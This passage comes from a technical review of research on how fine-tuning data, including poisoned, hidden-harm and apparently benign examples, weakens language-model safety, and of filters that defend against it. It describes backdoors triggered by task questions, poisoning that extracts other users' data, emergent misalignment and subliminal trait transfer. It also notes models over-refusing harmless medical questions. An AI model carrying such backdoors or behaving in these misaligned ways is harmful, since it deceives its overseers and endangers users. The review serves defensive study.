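CONCERT relies on at least one selector ranking the poison low, which is less likely when the poison is clean, competent text on the right subject. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied this kind of poison in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. It is meant to make a fine-tuned model reveal questions that other people contributed to the training data, which in the hospital's case could include patients' questions.

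They added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. An attacker who could only send prompts to the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B recovered 2.38% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word without the poisoning, and 8.44% with it. The model's answers to mathematics problems changed little by most measures. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, diluting the poison gave no protection, as the recovery rate stayed between 6.48% and 7.51% when the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

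Furukawa and Oprea then tried to filter out the poisoned examples with three anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest. They ran each one on the questions, the answers, and both together. Five of these nine set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best, a detector called CVDD run on the answers, found 38.8% of them, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

They also used a language model as a judge. The first requirement in its prompt was that an example serve the intended task of solving mathematical or coding problems, judged by the activity in the example and not just its mathematical vocabulary. The prompt also covered safety, privacy and whether the answer addressed the question. The poisoned examples were about mathematics but didn't practise solving problems, so under a strict reading they failed the first requirement. The judge caught 4.1% of them. Poisoned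 examples made up only 1.7% of those it rejected, slightly less than their share of the whole set, so it did no better than picking at random.

This is the closest test of a relevance rating against poison written to fit the task, and the rating failed. However, the rating was a single yes-or-no decision on five requirements rather than a ranking by relevance, and the judge had no information about the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which reports that data poisoning can survive data-level defences, used a more demanding design that gave one version of the judge a full description of the attack and included random removal of 10% of the data as a control.

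Changing the training method helped more than filtering did. Furukawa and Oprea's main experiments trained the model to predict both questions and answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the answers only, near-verbatim recovery from the poisoned model fell from 6.48% to 1.70%, close to the 1.19% for an unpoisoned model trained the same way. The attacker could still recover the gist of 2.94% of questions, compared with 1.80% without poisoning.

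### Harmful content inside a useful example

A filter that keeps or drops whole examples has a different problem when one example contains both good task data and harmful content. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers inside ordinary examples of school mathematics or dialogue summaries. Two guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful, blocked the harmful content far less often in these examples than when it stood alone.

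They didn't test a relevance filter, but it would be even less likely to remove these examples, since part of each one really is useful for the task. For the hospital, that part might be a sound answer about asthma.

The attack still worked when few examples contained harmful content. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with mathematics as the task. DR-SFT is An and colleagues' defence.

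| Training examples with hidden harm | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, DR-SFT | Mathematics score, ordinary | Mathematics score, DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.2% | 33.3% | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| 5% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| 1% | 31.8% | 16.3% | 73.8 | 72.6 |

The same kind of data can also create a backdoor. An and colleagues added examples in which the model refuses plain harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat then complied with 1.8% of harmful requests on their own, but with 85.5% when a mathematics question came first. Any question from the task could act as the trigger. A hospital that tested its model with plain harmful requests would see it refuse nearly all of them, even though the medical questions that staff ask every day could trigger the backdoor.

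DR-SFT works on individual tokens during fine-tuning. It compares two reference models, the original safety-trained model and a copy that An and colleagues deliberately made unsafe by training it on 2,500 harmful answers. A harmful token tends to be much more probable under the unsafe copy, while the two models roughly agree on harmless text. With the settings they used, the weight that a token receives in training is approximately

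weight ≈ min(1, 2 × p_safe / (p_safe + p_unsafe))

where p_safe and p_unsafe are the probabilities that the two models give the token. If both give it 30%, the weight is 1 and the model learns from it normally. If the safe model gives it 1% and the unsafe copy 49%, the weight is 2 × 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.04, so the token has almost no effect. The answer about asthma could therefore stay in the training set while the harmful passage beside it taught the model very little.

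The extra computation is small. On four H200 processors, making the unsafe copy of Qwen2.5-7B took 62 seconds, and scoring about 8,000 examples took 52 seconds. The protection is uneven. DR-SFT cut the success rate of the mathematics backdoor in Llama-2 from 85.5% to 26.3%. When the harmful content was inside dialogue summaries, with no backdoor, the attack success rate for Gemma-3-4B fell only from 90.0% to 75.4%.

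Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, developed a similar defence, TOSS, and compared it with DSIR, the relevance filter based on word counts. TOSS gives each token a score with the same form as Moore and Lewis's difference, but with a harm model in place of the general one:

score = loss(task model) − loss(harm model)

A token scores high when the harm model predicts it well and the task model predicts it badly. TOSS excludes the highest-scoring 10% of tokens from the training loss. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones, none of them written to evade a filter. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the examples, so a score of 50% means no improvement.

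| Method | Safety (Anthropic test) | Safety (HEx-PHI) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens dropped | 52.5% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| DSIR | 67.4% | 60.8% | 53.8% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |

Filtering with DSIR made the model safer than training on all the data, but on HEx-PHI it did worse than dropping random tokens. DSIR was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it discarded only 10% of the examples when about 20% were harmful, so even a perfect ranking would have left about half of the harmful examples in place.

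TOSS and DR-SFT both need samples of the harm they are meant to stop, so they are token-level harm filters. An and colleagues warn that DR-SFT may miss harmful tokens if the attacker uses a kind of harm missing from the unsafe copy's training data. For a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, the two reference models would probably give the German words similar probabilities, so the model would train on those words at nearly full weight and learn the switch.

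## Harm caused by data that belongs to the task

The safety case for a relevance filter assumes that harmful examples score low on relevance. An attacker can get around this by writing poisoned examples that score high. The assumption also fails when nobody has tampered with the data, because good, harmless examples of the task can weaken a model's safety training.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

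Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models on Alpaca and on Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly did somewhat less damage.

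Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something else, or training purely for helpfulness may work against caution. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect for ordinary audio data.

A harm filter is little help here. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can catch openly harmful examples but usually miss ones that look harmless but weaken safety.

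### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, investigated whether some harmless examples do more damage than others. They removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, then searched the rest for the 100 examples that most resembled known harmful ones. They measured resemblance in two ways, using the model's hidden states and using gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of those requests the model fully answered.

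| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 nearest to harmful data, by hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 nearest to harmful data, by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the requests. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, it answered 65.8% of them, which is close to the result for the harmless Alpaca examples that did the most damage.

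Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers to 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, even though the topics stayed the same. This may be because safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A refusal usually opens with an apology, so a model that has learned to open with "1." would be more likely to comply.

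The hospital's best data may well look like this. A medical target set should contain numbered instructions for using an inhaler and worked dose calculations, so a relevance filter would rank them highly.

The experiment closest to the hospital's situation used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems raised the attack success rate from 0% to 41.0%. The 100 problems with gradients most similar to those of harmful data raised it to 53.4%, and the 100 least similar raised it to 19.4%. Mathematics scores differed little, at 21.0% for the random and most similar sets and 19.2% for the least similar. Every problem is relevant to a developer who wants a mathematics model, so a relevance filter would keep all three sets, although the least similar set did far less damage than the most similar. The averages are rough, because the random and least similar results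 varied widely between runs.

Similarity to harmful data does not reliably identify harmful examples either. When He and colleagues ranked the mathematics problems by how similar their hidden states were to those of harmful data, training on the least similar problems did more harm (47.3%) than training on the most similar (18.3%). Ranking by gradients worked properly only when the comparison also included safe refusals.

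Some of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. These examples did less damage than random ones, but attack success still exceeded 52% under every form of safety training tested.

### Outliers, large gradients and high quality

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) later looked for damaging examples without comparing candidates with harmful ones. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 outliers, harmless examples that were unusual for the model. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the tuned model's answers averaged 3.47 with outliers from Alpaca and 3.71 with those from Dolly. With random examples, the averages were 1.13 and 1.21, about the same as the original model's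 1.18. A hospital that tested a random sample of its pool could therefore find no problem even if a minority of the remaining examples were damaging.

Answers of fewer than four tokens were especially damaging, though they also made the model less useful. This fits the explanation based on first words, because such short answers contain little beyond their first words.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the size of each example's gradient. They fine-tuned newer models on 3,000 examples from Dolly and measured attack success.

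| Fine-tuning data | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium-sized gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The largest gradients tended to come from tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the model would normally have written at length. Training on these examples also moved the model's predictions back towards those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training. Bach and colleagues think the examples partly reverse the effects of safety training, but their direct evidence from gradient directions is modest.

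LESS cannot account for this because cosine similarity ignores the size of a gradient. Gradients of (2, 1) and (20, 10) get the same relevance score, although a plain training step on the second example would move the model ten times as far. This could make medical exam questions with one-letter answers a problem for the hospital, because they are clearly on-task but their format is far from how a chat model normally answers.

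High quality doesn't guarantee safety either. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that quality filters often gave openly harmful examples low scores. But Llama-2-7B-Chat became more harmful after training on 100 examples that had passed a filter that discards 90% of the data. Some of the high-quality examples had gradients similar to those of harmful data.

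### Tracing the damage in a large collection

The experiments above used at most a few thousand chosen examples. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) worked at a more realistic scale in *Follow the Gradient*. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection covering many tasks, by how closely each example's gradient matched those of known unsafe answers. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned several models on the rest.

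For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of a jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37.0%. Removing a random 20% of the examples gave 52.0%, so the choice of examples mattered, not just the smaller training set. Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe gave 47.3%, almost no improvement. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 11.7% to 7.0%, but random removal alone lowered it to 9.7%.

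The removed examples came from across the collection, including 7.9% of one mathematics subset, 19.4% of another and 17.3% of a programming subset. A relevance filter for mathematics or programming would probably have kept them. In one mathematics subset, the removed examples more often contained failed attempts to run code, and in another they were more often simple arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these features cause the damage.

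Other filters also look for damaging examples directly, but they measure something other than relevance.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, on-task data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of flawed examples begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on answers whose code contained security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code requested for an educational reason.

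For a developer building a programming assistant, the insecure examples belong to the task. They answer ordinary programming requests with plausible code, so a text-based filter would find them very similar to good examples. In the educational version, the request states a harmless purpose, which prevents the misalignment. Those examples are still about programming and would get a similar relevance score, so the score would do little to separate them from the harmful ones.

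This result also contradicts the assumption that behaviour outside the task comes from data outside the task. The developer could remove every off-task example and still get a model that gives harmful advice about money or relationships.

Data that belongs to the task can also cause harm in the hospital's case. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on incorrect medical advice caused emergent misalignment. It also describes a possible explanation, which is that a model can reduce its error on bad answers by strengthening a harmful persona it learned earlier in training, and that this persona then influences its answers on other subjects.

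If so, bad code and bad life advice should push the model in similar directions. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 6,000 insecure programming examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They collected harmful answers to non-programming questions from models that were already misaligned, and compared the gradients of those answers with those of the programming examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a misaligned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for Qwen. Chance would be 50%.

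The same comparison was much less informative with the original models, before they had trained on insecure code. The figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. A developer who filters data before training can score it only with the original model, so this signal may appear too late to be useful.

### Bad examples with unequal effects

Removing some of the flawed examples may not help much. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,900 pieces of bad advice about cars, careers or education, training on each subject separately. They asked the models 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, ten times each, and had a language model judge the answers. After training on bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

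Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that figure. Paulo and colleagues then used influence functions to estimate each example's effect on the misaligned answers. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. So a filter that discards bad advice can make the model worse if it removes the less damaging examples and leaves the more damaging ones.

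They also trained models on small parts of the data. A random 5%, about 300 examples, produced roughly the same misalignment as the full set. The misalignment rate reached 60% with one selected 5% and only 20% with another. Even the less influential examples did some harm, but as with backdoors, the number of bad examples a filter keeps poorly predicts the damage.

How harmful an example looked only partly predicted how much it contributed to misalignment. The guardrail model WildGuard correctly rated all the bad advice as harmful, but removing the 20% it rated most harmful did not significantly reduce misalignment. The more influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, though these traits explained only part of the difference in influence.

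The most damaging examples also varied from model to model. For the car advice, influence scores correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 between most pairs of models. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the disagreement. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using other models' scores, the filtering generally worked less well than with OLMo's own. A supplier therefore can't produce one list of the worst examples that suits every customer's model.

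### Similarity between safety data and task data

A model's earlier safety training may also affect how much harm the task data does. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training is easier to undo when its examples resemble the task data.

To measure resemblance, they ran each example through a model without safety training and took the final hidden state of the answer's last token. They computed the cosine similarity between each safety example and every task example, then averaged the results:

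similarity of safety example s = average of cos(h(s), h(t)) over all task examples t

Here h is the hidden state. From about 7,700 safety examples, they selected three sets of 5,000: those with the highest averages, those with the lowest, and a random sample. They trained a base model on general instruction data and one of these sets, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

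| Model and stage | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before task training | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| After Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| After SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B before task training | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| After Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| After SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Models trained on the least similar safety data stayed safest in all four of these comparisons. The largest gap is 10.3 percentage points, for Llama-2-13B after SAMSum, but the gap was already 6.3 points before training on any task data. The smaller gaps for Llama-2-7B are cleaner evidence, because those models started out almost equally safe. The contrast is also weaker than it could be, since two sets of 5,000 drawn from about 7,700 examples must share more than 2,000.

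Some other results were stronger. With only 1,000 safety examples, the gap for Gemma-2-2B after SAMSum was 20 points. A few results were reversed. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on openly harmful examples, the model trained with the 5,000 least similar safety examples did slightly worse than the one trained with the 5,000 most similar. For Llama-2-7B, using all of the safety data also beat every set of 5,000 on both ordinary tasks, so a developer should not discard safety examples just because they resemble the task.

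Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on data close to the task covers too narrow a range and is easily overwritten. The mathematics of gradients offers a related reason. For one layer and one token, the gradient is the layer's input multiplied by the error signal at its output. The inner product of two examples' gradients is therefore

(input₁ · input₂) × (error₁ · error₂)

Suppose a safety example trains the model to refuse a question about a lethal dose, while a hospital example trains it to answer a question about the maximum safe dose. The two answers begin differently, so their error signals might have an inner product of −0.5. If the inputs are very similar, with an inner product of 0.9, multiplying the two inner products gives −0.45. By the one-step formula for gradients, this negative value means that training on the hospital example makes the refusal less likely. If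 the inputs have an inner product of only 0.1, the product is −0.05, so the effect is one-ninth as large.

Similar inputs make the two examples affect each other more strongly, but the error signals determine whether the effect is good or bad. If the hospital example taught a careful refusal, the same similarity would strengthen the safety training. The closeness of two data sets can therefore matter even when neither contains anything harmful, but a developer can't predict harm from closeness alone.

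A medical relevance filter could increase this kind of conflict by favouring questions about drugs, overdoses and self-harm, which safety training also covers. But Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data and kept the task data fixed, so they did not show that choosing less similar task data would protect the model. The hospital also usually can't see the safety data used to train a model it has downloaded.

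A relevance filter may also make the training set more uniform. In a preliminary experiment, Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by hidden states and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a group of lists. This did more damage than fine-tuning on He and colleagues' 100 examples nearest to harmful data. But the list format may explain much of the result, so it isn't clear that uniformity was the cause.

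### From small experiments to a full training set

Most of these experiments show larger differences between examples than a developer would see in practice. He and colleagues trained on 100 examples for five passes. Training on all of Alpaca for a single pass gave an attack success rate of 34.6%, about half the rate for the worst 100 examples. A real training set dilutes its worst examples with thousands of others, but ordinary examples can also do damage. Training on all of Dolly was more than five times as damaging as training on 100 random examples from it.

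Paulo and colleagues trained mainly on sets that contained only bad advice, whereas the hospital's pool should be mostly sound. When half the advice was good and half was bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. Insecure code or subtly wrong doses would be harder to catch, because recognising them takes expert knowledge.

The effects persisted at the scale of Tulu 3 but were smaller. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe answers reduced jailbreak success from 38.0% to 30.3%, but removing 40% left it at 39.0%. The hospital therefore can't assume that a stricter cutoff will make its model safer, even with a score designed to find harm.

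A relevance score can help the hospital predict whether an example will improve the model's medical answers, but not whether it will weaken refusals or change the model's behaviour elsewhere. None of these experiments compared relevant data with a random selection of the same size from a mixed pool. The hospital could make that comparison by running the test proposed for backdoors, with its random-removal control, and also giving both models and the original one the same harmful requests.

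## What a model keeps and loses when trained on task data alone

Emergent misalignment is one exception to the assumption that a model's behaviour outside the task comes from data outside the task. If the assumption otherwise held, a developer could remove an unwanted behaviour by leaving out the examples that seem to teach it.

### Removing the examples behind a behaviour

Rosser and Lee tried this in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They used the version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, that its developers then turned into an assistant. This version had completed pretraining and mid-training, a shorter stage that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data used to train the released assistant.

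They chose seven behaviours that appeared or grew with this tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They then used four kinds of method to score how much each training example contributed to each behaviour.

- **A language-model judge.** Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated it from −5 to 5. Its prompt told it to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the answer that might encourage the behaviour.
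- **A probe.** This is a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations. Rosser and Lee trained it on answers that clearly showed the behaviour and answers that clearly did not.
- **Activation shifts.** This method compares how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a training example with how it changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- **EKFAC.** This is an approximation to the influence function.

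For each method and behaviour, the researchers removed the top-scoring 10% of examples, retrained from the same starting model and asked the retrained model 100 test questions. They repeated this with 25% removed. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, except for refusals. This is surprising for the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 examples, fewer than 0.2%, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 examples chosen for their connection to the behaviour did not make the model use the phrase any less. The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks was probably due to poor fine-tuning, because that retrained model resembled the untuned one on every other behaviour too.

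The scoring methods had some use. In a positive control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed half of the data.

| Method of removal | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
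| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EKFAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than activation shifts did but left about twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed was again a poor predictor of how much misalignment remained.

The control was much easier than the main experiment because half of the data was bad and all the bad data came from one source. A relevance filter for almost any task except finance would probably also have removed it. The control shows that filtering can remove a behaviour that comes from a distinct block of data, but not that the methods could find a weak cause scattered through a large collection.

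### Training on coding problems alone

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the same starting model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The coding run produced roughly what a developer of a programming assistant would get by using a perfect relevance filter.

After training only on coding problems, the model still showed broad assistant behaviours: it leaned liberal and presented both sides of an issue. Bold text and reassurance about feelings were less prominent than after full tuning, and refusals did not increase.

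To check that particular examples caused the refusals, Rosser and Lee took the quarter of the full training set that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusing and added it to the coding data. The refusals came back, at a higher level than in a model trained on the full set without its top 10% of refusal examples.

Filtering this model's training data for relevance would therefore have left most of the unrequested behaviours in place and removed the main one that serves safety.

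### Behaviours that fine-tuning teaches or merely brings out

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that survived filtering. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread over the whole training set, so that no small group of examples is responsible. Or the model may already have learned them in mid-training as parts of an assistant persona, in which case almost any assistant-like data would bring out the whole persona.

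Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation for OLMo. Its mid-training data includes Tulu 3, which the later fine-tuning data partly reuses. The starting model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their tuning, so it had few chances to show any assistant behaviour. When they counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay," to steer it, the starting model behaved more like the tuned one. Clear gaps remained for bold text, reassurance and refusals, the three behaviours that were also weaker after training on code.

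They also repeated part of the experiment starting from a version of OLMo without mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for reassurance about feelings, but still less well than they had expected. The improvement supports the idea that mid-training had already taught the model many of the behaviours.

One reader of the post suggested that both explanations are true, and that the cues that bring out a persona are spread through the text in ways nobody can pick out. Another questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that stripping bold markers from the training data did not change how often the model used bold. In this reader's quick replication, removing bold from the right examples did help, and the starting model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. A third pointed out that the results provide no evidence about filtering pretraining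 data, and the authors agreed.

The tuned model also gave usable answers half as often as the released OLMo assistant, which did so 98% of the time, so a full-scale run might teach some behaviours that this one did not.

The hospital would normally download a finished assistant that already has these behaviours, so using only medical examples in the last stage of training gives the hospital little control over the model's politics or its manner outside medicine.

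### How a relevance filter discards safety examples

Many general-purpose collections include examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and these examples are irrelevant to most tasks. A strict filter for programming would drop a refusal to explain how to make a weapon, because the example teaches no programming. The hospital's filter might keep refusals about overdoses and drop those about explosives or fraud.

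How much this matters depends on the starting model. A developer who starts from a model without safety training, as Rosser and Lee did, may end up with an assistant that hardly refuses anything. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens the refusals of a safety-trained model, and the discarded examples might have helped to preserve them.

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small safety-trained models on medical instructions alone, which is close to what the hospital plans to do. All four models then gave harmful answers more often on one set of harmful requests, with rates of 0.9% to 8.8% before tuning and 13.4% to 19.4% after. But Sasaki and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a mixed pool, so the result does not show how much of the increase came from the lack of safety examples.

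### Adding safety data back

A developer can add a small amount of safety data after running the relevance filter. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven tasks, including the medical exam questions in MedQA. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples (about 92 in total for MedQA), from one of two public collections, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over three tests.

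| Safety data added | Attack success, all seven tasks | Attack success, MedQA | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 14.87% | 62.37% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23% | 78.38% | 61.90% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.70% | 11.58% | 61.35% |
| Aegis, random | 7.50% | 3.28% | 62.69% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.31% | 0.83% | 61.35% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made the model far less safe than adding none, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples in the dataset. A few dozen bad safety examples can evidently do more harm than thousands of medical questions, so the hospital has to vet its safety data at least as carefully as the rest.

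DataRx looks for examples that would teach the model a refusal it lacks. It takes 100 safe refusals and 100 harmful answers, runs them through the model, and averages the hidden states of each group to get a refusal centre and a compliance centre. Any question with its answer then gets a refusal score:

R = cos(hidden state, refusal centre) − cos(hidden state, compliance centre), averaged over all layers

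For each candidate, DataRx computes R for the refusal from the safety collection and for the model's own answer to the same question, then ranks candidates by the first score minus the second. Suppose the refusal from the collection scores 0.30. If the model's own answer is harmful and scores −0.10, the difference is 0.40 and the example ranks high. If the model already refuses and its answer scores 0.28, the difference is 0.02, so the example would add little.

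A simpler experiment supports this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues divided harmful questions into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired every question with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the answered questions made all three tested models safer than training on the refused ones.

Part of DataRx's lead over random selection probably comes from considering only refusals of harmful requests. Another method with the same restriction, which simply balances the types of harm, had an average attack success rate of 27.89% with BeaverTails and 6.04% with Aegis. So with Aegis, the choice of collection mattered much more than the ranking.

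Choosing the longest safety answers raised attack success to 53.74%, even with Aegis. Zhang and colleagues, too, suspect that refusals depend mostly on an answer's first few words.

When Zhang and colleagues varied how much safety data they added to school mathematics data, the safer models generally also refused more harmless requests. The hospital's model might likewise refuse to discuss a patient's normal dose of morphine.

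### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Safety examples are at least visible in the data, whereas in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues lists of three-digit numbers.
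2. The researchers discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is. It names cats more often than before.

Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, also built from number lists, is a version of this with a trigger.

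The effect depends heavily on the relationship between teacher and student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number lists passed between OLMo and Qwen models transferred no preference for cats, dogs or tigers in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a shared origin is not strictly necessary but makes the effect far stronger. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small Pythia models and measured the probability that the student would name the teacher's favourite animal. The second column of the table gives the share of students with a higher probability than every control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column covers only those students.

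| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Results differ on whether transfer occurs with full fine-tuning. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they added parameters to the low-rank adapters, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. Transfer also depends on the prompt. One student model trained by Nief and colleagues named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had seen in training, but 12.9% with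 no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

Simple number frequencies can carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and found that masking them removed most of the transfer.

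A text-based relevance filter would stop the simplest case by removing lists of numbers, which the hospital has no use for. Synthetic medical data is the greater danger. If a biased copy of the hospital's own base model wrote 10,000 sound answers about asthma, all of them would be relevant, and a reader might find nothing wrong with them. Nobody has shown that such answers would transmit a trait in this setting, but if they did, a relevance score would not detect it. The hospital should record which model wrote each synthetic example.

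Filtering text helps even less when a teacher supplies probabilities instead of examples. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote continuations of ordinary documents and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next token. The researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal, but the preference still passed to the student. Removing animal names from the training loss greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

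### Skills that are hard to learn from narrow data

Narrow training data can also leave a model without abilities that the task itself requires. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task to show how this happens.

The task uses parity, which is 1 if a group of binary digits has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, 1011 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Each input to the network holds 64 digits, plus four switches that show which question to answer. Four simple questions each ask for the parity of a different group of four digits. The hard question asks for the parity of all 16 of those digits.

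A network that can answer the simple questions can combine those answers to solve the hard one. If the four groups have parities 1, 0, 0 and 1, it only has to take the parity of those four results, which is 0. A network trained without the simple questions has to learn which 16 of the 64 digits matter all at once.

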